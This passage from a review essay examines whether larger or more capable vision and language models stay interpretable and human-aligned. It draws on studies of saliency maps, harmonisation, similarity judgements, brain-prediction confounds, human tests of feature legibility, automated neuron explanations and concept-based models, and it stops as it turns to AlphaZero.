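Some of the differences between models' maps come from their architecture. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that gradients contain fine checkerboard patterns, caused mainly by max-pooling, a step that shrinks a network's internal picture by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. An untrained network produced similar patterns, so they do not reflect anything the network has learned. Filtering can remove them, but the best filter differed between architectures, so comparing raw gradients from 84 different networks is risky. Still, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the trade-off remained after researchers shrank the maps 16-fold. That should remove most fine patterns, so they are unlikely to fully explain the trade-off.

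The type of map may also affect where agreement peaks. The 2022 study used raw gradients and included 13 networks trained to resist noise or attacks, but agreement peaked at DenseNet121, an ordinarily trained network. The 2025 study used smoothed gradients, and agreement peaked at an adversarially trained network. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) suggests that the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people because these models resist changes that would make a picture look unnatural more than changes that keep it natural, so their gradients resemble parts of natural pictures.

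Adversarial training makes networks rely more on visible features, so the later peak probably reflects a real difference. But the training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it could produce a peak at moderate accuracy even if accuracy had no effect on agreement.

The turning points are uncertain. Linsley, Feng and Serre name the model at each one but do not explain how they located it. For the Brain-Score data, they drew the rising and falling trends through the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and such a line can bend downwards for statistical reasons alone. If scores at every level of accuracy follow the same bell curve, the best of 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of four will be only 1.0 above it. Few models are highly accurate, so the best score among them would tend to be lower even if accuracy made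 no difference. Dividing the models at the highest point also makes a rise before it and a fall after it more likely. A convincing test would use a dividing line chosen in advance and check it on new models.

It is also unclear how well the human maps capture what people use. Players mark what they believe is important, and in ClickMe they may learn to mark whatever helps VGG16. The test with hidden pixels partly addresses this concern, because it shows how well people can recognise animals from the marked regions, but it doesn't show that people ignore everything else. The monkey neurons in the 2023 study responded to faces and also to surroundings that usually go with faces. If human vision works similarly, people may rely on backgrounds they wouldn't think to mark.

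People also tend to mark the centre of a photograph. Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one and compared it with the maps for individual photographs. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this average did, even though it ignores what is in each photograph. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how much they rely on the centre. Even if a model's maps matched people's exactly, they would not show whether the model uses the shape of a dog's muzzle or a faint pattern in its fur.

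### Training models to agree with people

If accuracy required models to rely on different regions, then forcing them to rely on the same regions as people should make them less accurate. Fel and colleagues tested this with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It trains a network to classify pictures and to match people's importance maps at the same time, by minimising

λ₁ Σ*ᵢ* ‖ *z*(P*ᵢ*(*g*))⁺ − *z*(P*ᵢ*(*φ*))⁺ ‖ + classification error + λ₂ Σ *θ*²

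Here *g* is the network's gradient map and *φ* is the human map. P*ᵢ* blurs and shrinks a map to the *i*-th of several sizes, so that the two maps must match in broad layout and in detail. *z* rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. The first term therefore penalises the network for differing from people on which regions matter most. The last term discourages large weights *θ*, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the first and last terms.

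Harmonised networks agreed with people much more and lost no accuracy. A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, well above any ordinary network in the study, and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose substantially, but its accuracy rose only slightly.

These scores alone would be weak evidence, because Fel and colleagues evaluate the networks on the same measure the method trains them on. A network might learn to produce human-like gradients without changing much about how it decides. But harmonised networks also improved on two tests they were not trained for, which changes to the gradients alone would not explain. In the test with hidden pixels, their accuracy rose in a way more like people's. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues harmonised six networks, which then predicted the responses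 of the monkey neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did.

Harmonisation therefore shows that a network can become more accurate while relying more on the regions that people consider important. It does not show that this is possible at the highest levels of accuracy, because Fel and colleagues did not harmonise a model as large as CLIP, which would have cost too much to train. The human maps also give a network extra information about where the object is, which could raise accuracy by itself. This advantage may shrink for models that have already learned from billions of images. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) extends the approach by using records of where people's eyes rest to train vision transformers towards human patterns of attention.

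Even when a model relies on the right regions, people may not understand its reasons. Colin and colleagues treat agreement with human perception as a possible predictor of how well people understand a model's features, and they knew of no earlier work that had tested this. Harmonisation also depends on people knowing which regions matter. People can mark a dog's face, but before the retina studies, no doctor could have marked the parts of a retina that distinguish men from women. A model harmonised with doctors' guesses might have missed the differences researchers later found.

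## Do larger models find the same things alike as people do?

Asking which things are alike can reveal some of what importance maps leave out. Someone who groups a lizard with a dog rather than a fern is treating the lizard and the dog as animals and ignoring that the lizard and the fern are both green. Researchers can ask a model the same question, even if it works only with words. The answers describe how the model represents things, which may not be how it makes decisions.

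### Two ways to measure likeness

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three things and picks the one that fits least. THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects, comes with 4.7 million such choices. An image classifier cannot follow instructions, so its choices have to be worked out from its internal activity, which is a list of numbers for each picture. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) multiplied the lists for each pair of pictures, number by number, and added up the products. They treated the pair with the highest total as the most alike and the remaining picture as the odd one out. Guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. Even a perfect model of human judgement would match only about two thirds of the choices in THINGS, because people disagree.

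Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole sets of items. If *D*ᵢⱼ is how different a system finds items *i* and *j*, then

RSA(A, B) = ρ(*D*ᴬᵢⱼ, *D*ᴮᵢⱼ), over all pairs with *i* < *j*

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the pairs and not the sizes of the differences. With *m* pairs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where δ is the gap between a pair's rank in one system and its rank in the other. Here is an invented example with four items, which make six pairs.

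| Pair | Difference for people (rank) | Difference for model (rank) | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | 0.30 (1) | 0.60 (4) | 9 |
| Lizard and fern | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (1) | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 0.70 (3) | 0.40 (2) | 1 |
| Dog and truck | 0.80 (4) | 0.50 (3) | 1 |
| Lizard and truck | 0.90 (5) | 0.80 (6) | 1 |
| Fern and truck | 0.95 (6) | 0.70 (5) | 1 |

The last column adds up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. The same numbers determine the odd one out in each triplet. From dog, lizard and fern, people pick the fern as the odd one out and the model picks the dog. People and the model agree on two of the four possible triplets. Nearly all the disagreement comes from one pair, the dog and the lizard. If the model rated them the most alike, ρ would rise to 0.94 and it would agree with people on every triplet.

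Neither score shows why a system finds two things alike. To find out, Mahner and colleagues described each object with a small set of properties that predicted the odd-one-out choices. They needed 68 properties for people and 70 for VGG-16, an image classifier. Two raters judged that most of the human properties were about meaning, such as being food or technology. More of the network's properties than of the human ones were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or combined appearance and meaning. The same was true of four other networks.

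The raters could classify all but 8.6% of the network's properties, compared with all but 7.4% of the human ones. The network differed from people mostly in how much weight it gave to properties that people can recognise. However, the method favours recognisable properties because it describes each object with only a few properties, and it leaves 16% of the variation in the network's similarities unexplained.

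### Dogs, fish and the top of the hierarchy

Human knowledge has levels of abstraction. A poodle is also a dog, an animal and a living thing. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected new odd-one-out judgements to test vision models at three of these levels. They then retrained the models on human-like judgements and tested them again.

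| Choice to make | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Between things of one category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Which thing lies outside a category | up to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before retraining, the best models could distinguish one category from another. They did worst at comparing broadly different things, where one classifier was hardly better than chance. That classifier's representation placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, lizards were closer to other animals. Models can score higher than people in this table because the answer counted as correct is the majority's, and individuals often give a different one.

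Models with greater general ability still had this problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both text and images. They did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

To retrain the models, the researchers first fitted a linear transformation of a large vision model's representation to the human choices in THINGS. This "teacher" then judged many triplets of ImageNet pictures, and the other models learned to imitate its judgements. A linear transformation can only stretch, shrink and recombine what a representation already contains, but the teacher still reached 61.7% on THINGS, where the limit is 66.7%. The large model must therefore already have represented much of what people use to judge similarity, but weighted it differently.

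Retraining the models to be more human-like usually improved their accuracy on other tasks too. When they had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. On ordinary photographs that models tend to get wrong and people don't, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The models also became more likely to be unsure about the same triplets as people. For triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

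### Do larger language models sort words as people do?

An earlier comparison of vision models by Muttenthaler and others had found that training data and training objective strongly predicted agreement with people, while size hardly mattered. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether this also holds for language. They gave 77 open-weight models, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, about 35,000 questions each, in the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?". From the answers they placed 128 objects in a space of 30 dimensions for each model, rotated and scaled that space to fit the human one, and calculated

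*R*² = 1 − (squared distance left over) / (total variation in the human space)

Larger models agreed more with people, with a correlation of 0.45 between *R*² and the number of parameters. The correlation with width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that encodes each word, was 0.54. When Studdiford and colleagues put all the characteristics into one regression, width and the amount of text a model can take in at once still predicted agreement, but total size and amount of training data no longer did. Larger models are usually wider, so growth may still make models more human-like, but the regression suggests that adding parameters without adding width would do little to increase agreement.

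Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the largest effect. Part of this may come from the test itself, because a model that has not learned to answer questions will give erratic answers however it represents the things it is asked about. Consistent with this, models that scored higher on a test of following instructions also agreed more with people (a correlation of 0.68).

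Capability predicted agreement with people better than size did. Agreement had a correlation of 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scores 90.9% on those tasks, agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, a much smaller model that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, agreed with people notably well. Knowing that a lion is more like a dog than a banjo evidently takes little capability, so the task may be too easy to show what the strongest models do differently.

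As models get larger, they may come to agree more with people about some kinds of meaning but not others. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, such as space, time, emotion and animacy (how alive something is). They ordered the models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Agreement with people rose with estimated size on eight dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy.

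The researchers also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well the ratings explained the similarity between the storyteller's activity and the listeners'. The models' ratings explained it as well as the human ratings did, but the individual dimensions contributed in different patterns. The models' contribution overlapped least with the human one on emotion, and the overlap did not increase in larger models. Animacy had the pattern least like the human one. Hong and colleagues count socialness as a third point of divergence, though larger models did agree more closely with people on it.

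They suggest that text alone teaches a model little about feelings and intentions, which people learn through their bodies and from one another. The evidence for the trend itself is weaker. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so their order relies on outside estimates, and the five models differ in much besides size. For the overall structure of the ratings, Hong and colleagues report significant differences only between GPT-3.5 and the other four models, so one weak model could produce most of the trend.

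There is less sign of a trend for figurative language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, on 40 questions such as whether the sentence is sarcastic. They compared the models' ratings with people's directly, then used RSA to compare which sentences people and models rated alike. With the clearer of two prompts, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, but its similarity structure correlated with theirs at only 0.64. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.69 and 0.49.

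Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different representations. The gap is not very strong evidence of that, because both figures come from the same ratings and neither uses the model's internal activity. For the direct comparison, they averaged the ratings over all the sentences of a kind, which removes much of the noise, but they used RSA to compare individual sentences. Some gap would therefore appear even if the model differed from people only by random error. With the other prompt, the gap was reversed for a small Llama model, which scored 0.31 on ratings and 0.49 on structure.

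The study also compared three Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. The largest model's similarity structure was more human-like for sarcasm and slang, but for emotional sentences the correlation with people's fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. The models belong to different generations, so these changes may not be due to size alone. Still, this is the second study in which larger models came no closer to people on emotion.

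### When more dimensions look like better understanding

Other studies use language models to predict how long people spend reading each word, or how their brains respond to it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better. Most of these studies fit a linear formula to the model's internal activity, as the studies predicting activity in the visual cortex did. Larger models have wider representations, so the formula has more numbers to work with.

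A larger model's extra numbers would help predict a person's reading times even if they had nothing to do with understanding. A network with random weights responds differently to different words and word orders, so its activity is a scrambled version of the text. The wider the network, the more likely it is that some combination of its numbers happens to follow the reading times.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested how much of the trend this explains. They first reproduced the trend across 25 trained models, with larger ones predicting the human data significantly better on three of five datasets. They then tested the untrained versions of the Pythia models, which Pythia's developers had also released and whose representations contain between 512 and 5,120 numbers. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained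 models also predicted the human data better at every depth tested.

Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained version to find how much training had added. They did this at four depths on each dataset. In 14 of the 20 comparisons, training added significantly less in larger models than in smaller ones. On three datasets, it added nothing in models with more than a few billion parameters. One of these was a set of brain scans with only about 200 to 300 sentences per person for fitting the formula, far fewer than the numbers the formula uses from the largest models. Ridge regression, which penalises formulas that rely heavily on many predictors, gave the same pattern.

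Subtracting the untrained model's score removes the advantage that larger models get from their width, but if the difference shrinks as models grow, that doesn't prove that larger models process language less like people do. The trained and untrained models may predict the same part of a person's behaviour in different ways, and the subtraction would then hide a real resemblance between the trained model and people. Choosing the same number of units from every model is a more direct control. Lin and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and others that did this and found no trend with size.

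The small advantage of larger DINOv3 models in predicting brain scans may have the same explanation. This is less of a concern for the three comparisons of language models with human judgements, because each uses the same number of dimensions for every model. Their results are accordingly more modest. Studdiford and colleagues, using 30 dimensions, found that agreement with people rose moderately with model size. Hong and colleagues, using 10, found a rise on some dimensions, and Bollepally and colleagues, using 40, found no consistent rise.

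### Models that agree with one another

Width causes a similar problem in tests of the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that models converge as they improve. Gröger and colleagues show that on some common measures, the score for two unrelated representations rises with the ratio of their width to the number of items. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

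To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole analysis many times. If τ is a score that such shuffled data reach only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score *s* is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, a standard measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards 0.45. For a measure that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall layout. They also don't agree on how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic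 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports that larger vision models agree more with language models under a loose criterion, and that agreement weakens as the criterion becomes stricter.

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) seem to find the opposite. They compared 16 language models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby items. The models' agreement averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 among only the closest neighbours.

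Gröger and colleagues ask whether agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla measure how much agreement there is at each distance. They also score agreement differently. If two models agree that cats, dogs and hamsters are the nearest things to a rabbit but disagree about which is nearest, that would count as full agreement in the first study and poor agreement in the second. Some of the drop to 0.10 may be statistical, since close neighbours differ little in distance and a small error can reorder them. Even so, fine distinctions are where a reviewer would most need to know that a model judges as people do, and models do not even agree with one another on them.

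Neither study includes human data, and agreement among models does not show that they agree with people, because two models can agree perfectly and both be unlike people. But models that closely match people must resemble each other. If two models each had a correlation of 0.9 with people, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. Muttenthaler and colleagues saw this happen with vision models, which represented things quite differently from one another until retraining made each more human-like, and then resembled one another much more.

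Models may also agree on which texts are alike for reasons other than meaning. Wu and Khosla gave models lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor grammar. Agreement between models was lower than for real sentences but still 0.31. The models may have been responding to spelling or length, and people might have no basis for judging which of those lists are alike.

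## Can people understand the features found inside stronger models?

Similarity comparisons show how a model groups things, but not whether a person could recognise the features behind the grouping. A more direct test is to show people examples that activate a feature and see whether they can recognise the feature in new examples.

### Choosing between two pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave people this kind of test for nine image models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and had learned from 1 million to 400 million pictures. The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more, so guessing would score 50%.

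People scored about 80% for every model. They scored no higher for models with more parameters or more training data, and slightly lower for the newest models than for the oldest, GoogLeNet (the InceptionV1 in Olah's example). When synthetic images designed to activate the unit replaced the photographs, people scored lower for more accurate models. That decline is weaker evidence, because researchers had developed the method for making such images mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each model, but not all of its settings.

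The 80% score overstates how well people understood the units. Of the two new pictures, one was normally among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most, and the other among those that activated it least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell almost to chance. People could recognise the pictures that activated a unit most without knowing much about how it responded to others.

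Colin and colleagues later found a flaw in the task. They repeated it for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating pictures to rule out an answer. For example, if the weakly activating pictures show corn, a new picture of corn is probably wrong, whatever the unit responds to.

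In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses if each model is compared with its own baseline, since the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But the reversal depends on subtracting the baseline. If the gain is measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, people covered about 57% for both models. The flaw therefore makes differences of a few points meaningless, but it does not show that scale helped.

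### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this flaw and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all about the same size.

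The study used features from sparse autoencoders because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers added a simple ImageNet classifier to each model and took one picture from each of 559 categories. For each picture, they tested the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. They therefore chose features by their contribution to the added classifier's decisions, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had chosen units without regard to their effect on the output.

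For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps of where it was active. In the pointing task, they clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 13,400 responses from 377 people passed quality checks.

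To score a click, let *p* be the proportion of the picture where the feature is less active than at the clicked point, and let *p*_μ be the proportion where it is less active than average. The score, called localizability, is

0.5 *p* / *p*_μ, if *p* is below *p*_μ
0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ), otherwise

A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active point scores 1. If 70% of the picture has below-average activity, a click on a point more active than 94% of the picture scores 0.9. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100.

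Plausibility is a score, computed with a version of CLIP, for how well a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. Mismatched descriptions average 0.19 on this score. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
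| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 (pictures alone) | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 (pictures alone) | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP (captions) | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP (captions) | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B outperformed all four foundation models on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but agreed on them least, and DINOv2 also ranked last in localizability and second to last in plausibility.

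The size of the gap in localizability depends on how the heat maps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with maps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2, while DINOv2 and SigLIP were still 9 and 16 points behind. People clearly had more trouble locating the features of DINOv2 and SigLIP, but the evidence that they also had more trouble with DINOv3 and CLIP is much weaker.

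Using ImageNet may also have favoured the models that learned from labels. Colin and colleagues trained the autoencoders and the added classifiers on ImageNet, and used its categories to choose which features to test. A model trained to predict category labels may well have features that correspond to named things. The foundation models may have equally clear features that matter for other tasks but rarely affect how they classify ImageNet images.

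Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. If ImageNet involved only a small part of what the foundation models represent, the same few features should have appeared repeatedly among those tested. That happened with CLIP, which had 545 different features, compared with 1,305 for ViT-B. But DINOv2 had 1,119, more than ViT-S, and still had the lowest localizability. The autoencoders also reconstructed the foundation models' activity slightly better than that of ViT-S and ViT-B. A stronger test would choose the features by their importance to another task, such as matching pictures with captions.

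### Is legibility unrelated to capability?

Colin and colleagues conclude that how well people understand a model's features is largely independent of what the model can do. They compared the three legibility scores with performance on three tasks and found no statistically significant correlations. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classifying ImageNet pictures, between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing a scene into labelled regions, and between −0.12 and 0.12 for telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object.

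That is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because there were only six models. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of −0.6 less than a quarter of the time. The measured correlation of −0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.93 to 0.54.

On classification and scene division, the estimates suggest that more capable models have less legible features. The six negative correlations overlap as evidence, though, because they come from the same models and the three legibility scores rise and fall together. The models that did best on ImageNet were also the foundation models, so their training, rather than their capability, could explain the pattern.

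Differences between models suggest that training matters. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP have similar accuracy on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 8 points higher than the other two on localizability. DINOv3 is among the most capable of the six and did about as well as CLIP. In the only comparison of sizes, the larger model, ViT-B, scored 86.0 and the smaller, ViT-S, scored 80.3. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between foundation models and the others might persist or reverse at larger sizes.

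### What made features easier to understand

The best predictor of legibility was how concentrated a feature's activity was. If *x* is a heat map with *n* pixels, its concentration is

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 if the activity is spread evenly and 1 if it is all in one pixel. Its correlations with localizability, plausibility and agreement were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82. If a feature is active only on an animal's eye, people can see what to describe. If it is active across half the scene, they have to guess what the active parts have in common.

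Some of this relationship may come from how the measurements were made, because the same kind of heat map determines both the concentration and the score for a click, as well as which parts of the photographs count towards plausibility. Of the three scores, agreement is the least affected because it compares only people's descriptions, and its correlation with concentration was barely significant.

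Models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do also had more legible features. Similarity to human choices in THINGS correlated with the three scores at 0.84 to 0.85, although results on a second dataset were weaker and not significant. Neither agreement with people on finer distinctions nor reliance on the regions that people consider important predicted legibility. These results are also tentative because they come from the same six models, but they could be tested on the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained on human-like judgements.

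Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features that people cannot readily make sense of. However, their tasks cannot distinguish such a feature from a familiar one that is hard to guess from nine photographs. The tasks also don't show whether people could learn to recognise the features they missed. The participants had no lessons, unlike the ophthalmologists in the retina study and the chess grandmasters.

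### Language models that explain features

A large model can have millions of features, too many to test on people, so researchers often ask another model to explain them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, introduced an influential method. GPT-4 receives text marked with how active a neuron was at each word, and writes a short explanation of what activates it. GPT-4 then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

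OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Most explanations scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had one that scored at least 0.8. The method worked even less well on larger models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability* that its scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

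Superposition may explain many of the poor scores, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no short explanation. But a neuron may also represent one concept for which people have no word. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that superposition is a large part of the explanation. The researchers searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for the combinations, on a version of the test that includes the texts that produced the strongest activations. But because the search selected combinations that were easy to explain, the result doesn't show that the model bases its decisions on them.

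Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features differ from neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that 82% of the features examined had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. The drop in scores for neurons in larger models may therefore not apply to autoencoder features.

Comparing published scores for small and large models is a risky way to look for a trend, because the scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one of the two dominant scoring systems costs about 150 times less than OpenAI's. It asks a model only whether a passage should activate the feature, not how active the feature will be at each word. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four scoring methods on features from a model with 160 million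 parameters and one with 8 billion. For every method, the scores depended more on choices such as which texts to use and which model writes the explanations than on the type of autoencoder.

With OpenAI's method, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores for the smaller model. For three of the four methods, the ten best-explained features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores were more stable, so a study that used one procedure on models of many sizes could still detect a trend. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test the effect of model size.

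A reliable score would still measure only how well one language model can use another's explanation. Scores rise when a stronger model writes the explanations, even though the features stay the same. OpenAI found that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, which is some evidence that the scores reflect human understanding. But *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that automatic explanations often contain invented details or are too general. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that finding many features that match human concepts is not enough if others cannot be interpreted, because researchers also need to know how the two kinds interact.

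### Models built from named concepts

Developers can also train a model to use concepts that already have names. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They used another language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and used a third model to label the training text with those concepts.

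A language model normally turns its final list of numbers, *h*, directly into a score for each possible word. Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

Here *k* is the sum of the named concepts, each weighted by how strongly the model detects it. The second part, *u*, is a similar sum over a much larger set of concepts that the model forms during training and that have no names. The remainder is ε. If *W*_y is the list of weights for word *y*, the word's score is

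*k*·*W*_y + *u*·*W*_y + ε·*W*_y

People can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the model's choice of a word. Tools that analyse an ordinary model after training cannot guarantee this.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with the same concept module, using amounts of computing power that spanned a thousandfold range. Some of the models predict the next word, and others, like Steerling-8B, fill in hidden words. Four measures of interpretability improved in both kinds as computing power increased.

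| Measure | What it tests | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model detects the concepts that the labelling model assigned to a passage | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Independence loss | Whether the named and unnamed parts carry different information | 1.55 (lower is better) |
| Concept contribution | How much of a word's score comes from *k* and *u*, not ε | 0.876 out of 1 |
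| Known concept alignment | Whether the words that a concept promotes fit its name, as rated by a language model | 3.77 out of 5 |

None of these measures directly tests whether people understand the features. Concept contribution is the most misleading, because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If named concepts add 1 to a word's score, unnamed concepts add 8 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 90%, although only 10% of the score comes from named concepts. The important figure for a reviewer is the share from named concepts alone (*k*). Measuring it in models of different sizes could show whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger.

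The concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, regardless of the text, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The improvement with computing power may be real, but Steerling-8B's loss does not show that the model detects concepts well.

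Known concept alignment comes closest to measuring whether a person would recognise a concept. It improved mainly with more training text, rather than more parameters. A concept can still carry more information than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A reviewer who saw only the name would miss part of the reason for the decision, even though the calculation would correctly show how much the concept contributed.

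To test the concept names on people, the researchers showed nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with a particular concept, and asked them to name the concept. The annotators considered 55% of the lists recognisable and 17% incoherent or noisy, with the rest in between. In a second round, people rated how well different names fitted the lists. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that people can understand the names. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study does not show that the concepts inside the model mean what their names suggest. It also did not compare models of different sizes.

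The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues found that the module caused a small change in how quickly performance improves with computing power, and that this change stayed fixed as scale increased. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect, since the other models also had more training. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the module would give a clearer answer.

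Like harmonisation in vision models, this approach shows that developers can push a model towards human concepts without making it useless. It does not show that ordinary models adopt such concepts as they grow, because it explicitly rewards models for detecting named concepts during training.

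## What do chess and Go programs that far surpass people show?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Unlike Steerling-8B, it had no guidance towards human concepts, so any human concepts it learned must have come from the game.

Games also offer an unusually clear measure of capability. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

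1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

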